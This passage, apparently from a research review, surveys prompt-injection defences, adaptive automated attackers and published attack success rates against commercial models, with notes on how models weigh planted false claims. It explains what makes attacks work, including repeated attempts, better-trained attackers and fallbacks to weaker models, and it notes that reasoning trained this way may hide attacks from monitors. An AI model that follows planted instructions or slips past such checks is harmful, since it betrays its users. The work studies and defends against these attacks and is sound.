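The teacher's copy of the page doesn't contain the planted instruction, so the teacher doesn't follow it, even though it has no special resistance to attacks. A developer can provide this clean copy in training because they planted the instruction themselves, but nobody can provide a clean copy of a stranger's web page when the assistant is in use.

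The formula also shows what the student is aiming for. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, A_t equals

−KL( π_θ(· | p_a, z_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | p_c, z_<t) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The student does best when it responds to the attacked page exactly as the original model would respond to the clean one. OpenAI's first paper on the instruction hierarchy had a similar aim in 2024, but it trained the model on finished replies.

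Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on about 19,000 examples built from the same public collection that Meta-SecAlign uses. They planted instructions at the start or end of the data and did not use a judge or an adaptive attacker.

Their hardest test was PISmith, a method published in 2026 that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defence. The attacking model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 examples. It then wrote ten attacks for each of 1,024 cases from SEP, the benchmark that uses witness words, and the defence failed a case if any of the ten worked. To avoid counting replies that only quoted the witness word, the researchers also required all six verdicts from two judge models to agree that the attack had worked. The GRPO column in the table shows a comparison model that Peng and colleagues trained themselves, using rewards from a judge.

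| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six fixed attacks on SEP | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Attack success, PISmith on SEP | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| Attack success, fixed attack on AgentDojo | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 92.8% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | 74.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
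| Average usefulness, seven benchmarks | 88.1% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.1% |

PISmith beat Meta-SecAlign almost as often as it beat the undefended model, which is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' findings. Against SecOPD it succeeded in 9.0% of cases with ten attempts at each, or about 1% of attempts if they were independent. Its success rate against the GRPO model was between those two, and that model lost more of its usefulness. The GRPO result is weak evidence about IH-Challenge, which also uses reinforcement learning, because Peng and colleagues used fixed attacks and a judge, while IH-Challenge uses an adaptive attacker and scoring scripts.

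The result also complicates the comparison with image classifiers. SecOPD is trained without an adaptive attacker, yet it resists one far better than its predecessor does. This may be because training a model to match the clean reply token by token makes it less likely to learn shortcuts. For example, a model that learned to ignore whatever came last would do badly on every example where the real task came last.

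The results for agents are weaker. SecOPD barely improved on Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate in AgentDojo and completed fewer tasks under attack. In the benchmark's simulation of Slack, a workplace chat program, the fixed attack still succeeded 24.8% of the time, and the model completed only about half of its tasks. Peng and colleagues ran PISmith only on SEP's text tasks, with the model's reasoning switched off, so the 9.0% doesn't show how an agent would fare against an attacker who adapts.

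SecOPD may also make attacks harder to detect for software that monitors the model's reasoning. The student learns to reason as if the planted instruction weren't there, so its written reasoning doesn't mention anything odd in the page.

### Matching activations

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, also compare a model's response to an attacked input with its response to a clean one, but they compare activations, the numbers inside the model, before it writes anything. Their loss is

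L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(p_a)[ℓ, t] − h_0(p_c)[ℓ, t] ‖²,

where h_θ and h_0 are the activations of the trained and original models at layer ℓ and token t. The sum covers only the tokens shared by the ends of the two inputs, typically about six template markers just before the reply. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and this method needs to supervise none of them.

Shah and colleagues compared training a model to match activations with ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's clean replies. They used five reasoning models and trained a separate attacker against each. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, matching replies worked better against fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against that defence and 37.0% of the time against matching activations. Testing only fixed attacks would therefore have led a developer to choose the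 defence that was weaker against an adaptive attacker. Matching activations also did better on three of the other models, though only slightly on Gemma-4-E4B, where neither method gave much protection. On Phi-4-reasoning, matching replies was more robust, but the model got worse at its ordinary tasks.

### Training the attacker as well

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, put the attacker inside the training loop, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Their attacker can plant text at several points during one task and see what the agent does after each attempt. If the first planted instruction fails, it can write the second one to suit. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, receives a reward of

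- 1 if it completes the user's task and the attack fails,
- −0.2 if it does neither what the user nor what the attacker wanted,
- −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task.

An agent can't earn a positive reward by stopping whenever something looks suspicious. The agent and the attacker also train against older versions of each other, so that the agent stays resistant to earlier attacks.

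In the last stage, the researchers ran the trained attackers against two stronger models and kept 5,760 runs in which those models finished the task safely. They then trained the agent to imitate those runs. Across 1,187 cases, the attack success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

In co-evolution and refinement, training the attacker and the agent together accounts for only part of this result. After that stage alone, the attacker still succeeded 25.8% of the time, and imitating stronger models brought the rate down further. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that skipped the joint training and imitated stronger models under fixed attacks. The attacker succeeded 15.0% of the time. Using runs made under the trained attackers lowered that to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained agent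 lowered it to 0.25%. The agent still depended on having better models to copy.

The main test used an attacker from the same training process, so it is a poor guide to what other attackers might try. When four saved attackers had two attempts each, the success rate over all eight attempts rose to 5.0%. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the training lowered the success rate from 37.4% to 14.1%. AgentLAB's tasks also differ, but 14.1% is probably a better estimate of a new attacker's success rate than 0.2%. The main attacker also seems rather weak, as it succeeded only 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4, which had none of this training.

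### When more attacks make a worse defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that training a model against a stronger attacker may not protect it better against new attacks. They ran two attacking methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and trained one copy of the model on each method's successful attacks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. They then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 hard cases. At worst, the new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

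That is 19 cases against 11, a difference too small to show much on its own. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* reports that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. It also reports 7,132 attacks in the PISmith collection and 4,282 in the RL-Hammer collection.

He et al. think the larger collection contained too many versions of the same few tricks. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, its rewards encourage it to repeat that trick. Both methods encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could pass its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent can therefore train on thousands of such variations and learn about only one weakness.

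The same group had encountered this problem earlier in the year in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a defence called RETA. When they added RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of fixed ones, the trained model became *more* vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

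Their solution rewards an attacking model for new strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack in words, and an encoder turns the description into a vector x. The system then tries to build x from a small number of strategies it already knows, by choosing weights w that minimise

½ ‖x − Vw‖² + λ ‖w‖₁,

where the columns of V are the known strategies. The second term penalises using many of them at once. A judge model reads the descriptions of the strategies with the largest weights and rates, from 1 to 5, how well they explain the new attack. The attacker earns a bonus of 1 − (rating − 1)/4, so a familiar trick in new words earns nothing and an unfamiliar one earns up to 1.

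In a trial of this bonus, the researchers trained a new defender on each successive batch of attacks. With the bonus, attacks from an unseen family succeeded 50% of the time against the first defender and 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trend was better with the bonus, but the final rates differed by only five points. Nobody has checked the judge's ratings against human opinion.

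RETA also requires the model, before each tool call, to point out anything in the latest tool output meant to redirect it and then explain why the planned call follows from the user's request. An attacker can keep rewording a planted sentence but can't change the request, so the model has something stable to check against. The average success rate of six adaptive attacks fell from 32.1% to 2.9% on a 4-billion-parameter model and from 14.2% to 3.8% on an 8-billion-parameter model.

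He and colleagues examined the remaining failures. In some, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out, which resembles the failures at the last step in studies of the instruction hierarchy. In others, it distrusted everything that came from a tool, including details the user had asked it to look up, which would make it hard for an assistant to use the drill shop's repair guide.

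PIPETTE combines the search for new strategies, reasoning about the user's request, and token-level feedback like SecOPD's. Attackers that revised their texts over about 250 tries succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 hard cases on the three models tested this way. The smallest model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (65.0% against 61.9%), so its extra resistance did not come from abandoning tasks.

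### How strong were the attackers?

Peng and colleagues reduced PISmith's success rate by about 90%, and the other methods produced similar reductions in some tests. These results improve on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign and show that training can do better than it did in the failures of 2025. How well the gains hold against a new attacker depends on how strong the earlier attacks were.

An attack's success rate on an undefended model gives some idea of its strength. The search in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded every time against the undefended Llama, and PISmith succeeded 97.9% of the time against the undefended Qwen. In the RETA tests, the six attacks averaged only 32.1% on the undefended 4-billion-parameter model, even though the researchers had chosen cases they knew to be vulnerable. Meta-SecAlign's average in the same tests was 12.5%, compared with 94% to 96% in the other two studies.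 The models and tasks differ, but a low rate under those six attacks is clearly weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate under PISmith. Averaging the six attacks also understates the risk, since a real attacker would use whichever worked best. The best attack against RETA was a search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, which succeeded 7.5% of the time on the smaller model.

The number of cases matters too. With 40 cases, 7.5% means three successes. Even if no attack works in 40 independent cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence.

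All five newer defences were tested on open models with between 1.7 billion and 27 billion parameters. Larger models may be easier to train this way because they follow instructions more reliably, or harder to protect because they can carry out more complicated orders, and these studies don't show which. The adaptive attackers were all programs, and some ran on models with only 4 billion parameters. In the 2025 competition, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the automated search had failed. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break SecOPD, and they advise developers to keep using filters and limits on an agent's actions.

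## How often do planted instructions succeed against deployed models?

Most of the evidence on how commercial models handle planted instructions is in *system cards*, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards are the most detailed. Planted instructions succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 model in between 0% and 91% of attempts, depending on the task, the attacker's strength and which safeguards were on.

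### How the tests work

Anthropic tests its models in four settings: coding, calling tools, browsing the web, and "computer use", in which the model operates a graphical interface as a person would. Many of the attacks come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in *red-teaming*, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Gray Swan turns these competitions into benchmarks by keeping attacks that worked on several models and replaying them against new ones. Its Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) covered only tool use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, ART had become so easy by May 2026 that it no longer distinguished recent models from one another. Its successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), also covers coding and computer use. The planted instructions in IPI are meant to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as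 stealing data, deleting files or sending money.

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker. For the coding tests, Shade practises on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gets 200 attempts at each one against the new model. For the browser tests, professional red-teamers wrote attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed each attack ten times against later models. Anthropic classes both sets of tests as adaptive attacks, but much of the adapting happened on older models. They are harder than an ordinary static test but easier than one in which attacks are revised against the new model.

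Anthropic reports most results with and without its system-side safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of *probes*, small detectors that use the model's internal activations to check each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. A stronger configuration, called auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks.

### Results by setting

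The table combines results from the May card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 (July) and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 (September). Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models reasoned before answering. "On" means with probes, except in the browser results from July onwards, where it means auto mode.

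| Model | Setting | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.5%, 5 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
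| Fable 5.1 | Coding | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

A single success rate for a model means little when results vary this much between settings. Opus 4.6's results varied even more in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in computer use without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the computer-use rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

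A newer model can be less resistant than its predecessor. Shade succeeded in 2.34% of coding attempts against Opus 4.7 and 7.03% against its successor, Opus 4.8. In computer use, the rate rose from 0.46% to 7.14%. Anthropic accepted the increases because Opus 4.8 mistook harmless content for an attack less often and disrupted legitimate tasks less, which Anthropic considered a better balance overall. A more capable model can also be less resistant than a weaker one. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a less capable line than Opus, compared with 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5.

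The zeros in the browser rows, which led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, depended on auto mode. Without it, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The red-teamers had also developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to revise them against auto mode. Even if we treat the scenarios as a random sample, zero successes in 129 is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

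Still, the safeguards clearly accounted for much of the robustness in the browser. With the May card's safeguards, Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 5 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode in July, the same model was vulnerable in only 1, so the improvement came from the system around it. Probes helped much less in computer use. They cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by about a quarter, but the number of vulnerable scenarios rose by one because an attack that had failed 200 times without probes happened to succeed once with them.

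### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The table compares measured results with the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. These Claude results were all measured without prompt-injection safeguards.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
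|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | nearly 100% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark was probably ART, which Anthropic used in that model's card.

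The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, because p varies between scenarios. If scenario i has its own probability p_i, the expected result is

ASR(k) = average over i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

This average is never higher than the figure the simple formula gives for the average p. Extra attempts help the attacker most in scenarios that are somewhat vulnerable. They add little where the first few attempts will probably work, and nothing where no attempt can work.

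A simple version fits Opus 4.5 well. Suppose attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The average chance of at least one success is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, for one attempt, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or 34%, for ten attempts, and 63% for a hundred. These are almost exactly the measured rates. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the variation may be between attacks rather than scenarios, but the pattern is hard to explain if every scenario is equally vulnerable.

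Opus 5's result in computer use is the extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so the attacker's success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The average of 0.54% would therefore overstate the risk for most users and greatly understate it for anyone whose task resembled that one scenario.

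A stranger who plants a page can also make many attempts, one each time someone's assistant reads it. If a hidden sentence on the drill page works on 0.2% of visits, it will redirect about 20 of every 10,000 customers on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. A low success rate therefore protects an individual user much better than it protects everyone who visits a popular page. An attacker who can practise will also plant the sentence that works best rather than an average one.

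### A stronger attacker

The coding results depend heavily on how well Gray Swan has trained Shade. In early 2026 Shade found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version. That version succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in May and 0.56% against Opus 5 in July, which looked like a large improvement in the model.

Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. In the September card, the new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With probes on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate without probes, at 19.47%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate with them, at 12.80%, though Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

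Anthropic calls this a stress test and doubts that real attackers are so well placed, since they seldom know the exact task and risk detection if they keep trying. Shade had also practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used for the test, so 91% is not a good estimate of the risk to an ordinary programmer. But an attacker can install a popular coding tool and practise on it in private, risking detection only when they send out the finished attack. More importantly, the July figure measured resistance to only one attacker, and within about two months a better one was succeeding most of the time.

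IPI shows a smaller version of the same effect. The chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the July version to 4.8% in the September version, which had 37 scenarios instead of 28 and 1,804 attacks instead of 1,130. The developer had not released a new Opus 5 in between. Part of the change may come from an additional safeguard in the September tests that sometimes replaced the model.

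### A safeguard that sends work to an older model

This extra safeguard is meant to stop users from misusing a model for hacking or biological weapons. When its classifier flags a request, the system passes it to an older model, usually Opus 4.8 for hacking requests. The September tests were the first to include these *fallbacks*, even in the results without probes.

In coding, falling back to Opus 4.8 made prompt injection *more* likely to succeed. In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fallbacks also help explain why the attack success rate for Opus 5 in the same test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Planted instructions in a coding task often resemble hacking,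 so the classifier may well have triggered a fallback just when the stronger model was most needed.

Against the newer Shade, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again came through the fallback. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without failing. However, the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so those 2,826 may have been easier. Testing the model alone fairly would require switching off the fallback.

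On IPI, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in runs that fell back (0.06%) and runs that didn't (0.07%). But in the browser, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through a fallback. A user of Fable 5.1 can therefore get an older model's resistance to attacks without having chosen that model. Anthropic reports that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios and that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

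The September card also corrects a mistake. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models reason before acting. The July card gave Opus 5 an attack success rate of 0.39% in computer use without reasoning. The corrected rate is 3.57%, compared with 0.18% with reasoning on. Reasoning seems to help Opus 5 considerably in resisting planted instructions in this setting.

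### Models from other developers

IPI gives the best comparison between companies, because Gray Swan replays the same attacks against every model. In July, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another developer, with a 16.5% chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, almost unchanged from GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The less capable GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, were at 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%).

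On the larger September version, planted instructions succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rates for most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with tools.

The comparison worked against Claude because Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models ran as they do for the public, possibly with safeguards of their own. The choice of attacks could have favored either side, because attacks written in a competition work best on the models they were written against. Anthropic therefore said its July result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, and by September it reported only models that had not been targets in those competitions.

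Claude may also have been better prepared for the styles of attack common in Gray Swan's tests, because Anthropic works closely with Gray Swan and trains new models on attacks that outside testers find. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the connection is a reason to want similar results from a tester with no link to any developer.

OpenAI publishes figures from its own tests, whose categories don't match Anthropic's. VentureBeat singled out the Opus 4.8 card for separating results by setting, unlike other developers' cards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added results to the GPT-5.6 card showing few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content.

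GPT-6 Sol, the next generation after GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same gap. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 300 times as often as direct attacks (0.01%). The 2.87% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on single IPI attempts, because the attacks differ and OpenAI's test may be harder or easier.

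### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports, but warns that Opus 5.5 follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models did. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions only that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Shade's newest version succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5, so a more resistant model could still be vulnerable to many attacks.

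The smallest model in the family, Claude Haiku 5.5, followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it roughly matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly in computer use. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that protect the model in products. Haiku's resistance matters because companies tend to choose small, cheap models for repetitive work such as sorting email or reading web pages, which exposes the models to a lot of text from strangers.

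*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company that does not develop any of the models it tests. It uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and bases its attacks on ones PromptArmor has found in real systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and knows of no other benchmark in which an attack on that model has succeeded. If that is right, a perfect score for Gemini 4 Carbon on another benchmark would reflect the limits of that benchmark. However, PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has its own interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

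### How independent is the evidence?

Most of these figures come from tests that a developer ran or helped set up, and the developer chose which figures to publish. Government institutes contributed to the Gray Swan tests. The UK AI Security Institute worked on both ART and IPI, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on IPI. But Gray Swan ran the models through the benchmarks, and the developers also helped build IPI. The Gray Swan tests are therefore better evidence than a private test with unknown rules, but less independent than a government inspection would be.

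Public competitions put more pressure on a model, because people can adjust their attacks to its responses. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with 12 scenarios, four each in coding, browsing and tool use, and gave prizes for planted instructions that worked. It hid the models' identities, so competitors couldn't single out one company's model by name. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in robustness, and ahead of the comparable models from other developers. Claude ran without its extra product safeguards, while the other models ran in their normal public form.

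The contest's success rates are harder to interpret than its ranking. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, with no such limit on failed attempts, so repeating a reliable method could not raise the rate. Participants also had only a week to find new attacks. Anthropic had not finished setting up a similar contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the July figures lack this check.

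The changing tests make it hard to measure progress over time. Anthropic replaced ART with IPI, then enlarged IPI, changed Shade twice and reduced the browser scenarios from 129 to 110. On ART, the chance of breaking the model within 100 attempts was 63.0% for Opus 4.5 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8, but the older figure may include direct attacks by the user as well as planted instructions, because Anthropic used to report both. Comparisons between models in the same card are the safest. They show real improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with the browser rate falling from 31.5% to 3.70% on the same attacks and without safeguards.

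The small number of scenarios limits even these comparisons. With 14 computer-use scenarios, one lucky success changes the share of vulnerable scenarios by seven percentage points, and thousands of repeated attempts don't show how a model would handle tasks that nobody included. The scenarios also focus on harmful actions that a program or judge can check, such as a payment or a deleted file. If a false claim on a page led an assistant to tell a customer that the drill's warranty lasts ninety days, none of these tests would count that as a successful attack.

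## How do models weigh a claim in context against what they know?

A model that reads "ninety days" on a page about the drill's warranty has to decide how much to believe it.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict. The context may contradict what the model learned in training, documents in the context may contradict each other, or the model's own knowledge may be inconsistent, so that it answers differently when someone rewords the question. The false warranty page could cause either of the first two. The model may have learned the drill's two-year warranty in training if the drill is popular, but if it is new or obscure, the model has only the ten retrieved pages to go on.

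### Why a model has to believe its context

A model that always preferred its own knowledge would be safe from false pages, but it would gain nothing from retrieval, which is meant to supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured the benefit of retrieval with 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, sports records and news. GPT-4o answered 46.7% correctly from memory and 94.1% when given a correct document. On news, most of which was too recent to be in its training data, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

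The researchers then put errors into the documents. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved dates by up to a century, and replaced names with others that ranged from similar to comical. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was right, both models gave their own wrong answer in only about 4% of cases.

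Models were more likely to follow small errors than large ones. In one example, the true maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg a day, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency gives limited protection, since an attacker can choose a believable figure. For example, changing a two-year warranty to ninety days cuts it to about an eighth of its length, but the new figure is believable because many products have ninety-day warranties.

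Models also preferred the document less when they were more confident in their own answer. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, that preference fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusts for their different scales, and keeps the answer with the higher score. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made the model reject correct documents about four times as often.

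GPT-4o kept its correct answers more often when four related documents were added alongside a false one. It followed the false document 38.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% when that document was alone. The drill shop's assistant reads ten pages, so it may be somewhat less likely to follow a false page than a model that reads only one.

### What kind of evidence convinces a model?

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models judge conflicting web pages by the cues a person might use, such as references or a careful tone. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect real web paragraphs supporting each answer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to answer only from the text. A paragraph's *win rate* is the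 share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported, averaged over several opposing paragraphs and both orders.

The researchers next edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they made the paragraph more obviously relevant to the question, even when the edit was a single sentence that left the evidence unchanged. The search step also scores pages on relevance, so the same edit could help a false page get retrieved and then win. The five models date from 2023, and the correlation between relevance and win rate was weak for GPT-4, the most capable of them.

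Newer models do respond to a named source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They measured how much each answer's probability changed when they added a source to each fact. Eleven of the 13 models preferred facts from governments and newspapers to facts from private individuals and social media users. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The sources were also only names in the text, so an attacker could falsely attribute a claim to a newspaper.

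### A professor, a friend and a dog

These studies show which claims models adopt, but not how much a claim *should* change a model's answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues measured the size of this effect in October 2026 and compared it with an ideal size. For each of three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B), they chose 800 four-choice exam questions and one target answer per question, which could be right or wrong. They then added a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the target was correct. The model reasoned freely before answering, and the researchers repeated each case 500 times (200 for SmolLM3) to estimate how often it chose the target.

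They measured the effect in *log-odds*. If an answer has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Adding Δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^Δ. This scale is useful because the same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Multiplying the odds by seven raises a probability of 40% to 82%, but raises 90% only to 98%.

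In all three models, the average shift in log-odds was roughly constant across targets that the model would have chosen 10% to 90% of the time without a hint. The professor's hint added 3.86 to the log-odds in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, multiplying the odds by about 47 and 31. The dog's hint added 2.40 and 2.08, multiplying the odds by about 11 and 8. The friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's.

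A shift of this size can make an unlikely answer more likely than not. If Qwen assigns a 10% probability to a wrong answer, the odds are 1 to 9. The dog's average effect raises them to about 11 to 9, a probability of 55%.

The whole set of answers followed a pattern called an *exponential tilt*. If π(j) is the probability of answer j without the hint, and the hint names answer i, then the new probabilities are proportional to

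π(i) · e^Δ for the hinted answer, and π(j) for every other answer.

A hint raises the probability of the answer it favors and lowers the others in proportion. Suppose the four answers start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a hint multiplies the odds of the first by seven. The weights become 2.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their total gives about 82%, 9%, 6% and 3%. The last three answers are still in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Fitting a tilt to each case gave an average error 95% to 99% lower than assuming the hint had no effect.

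Individual questions varied widely around the average. Guo and colleagues split each shift into two parts,

Δ = α_s + η(q, i),

where α_s is the strength of source s and η(q, i) is how easily the model moves towards answer i on question q. A question on which the dog had a large effect was usually one on which the friend did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. An attacker could therefore learn from one kind of source where another would work.

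### How much should a source count?

Suppose a source names the right answer with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If the answer it names is right, the chance of it naming that answer was r. If some other answer is right, the chance was (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers, so the log-odds should shift by

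log( 3r / (1 − r) ).

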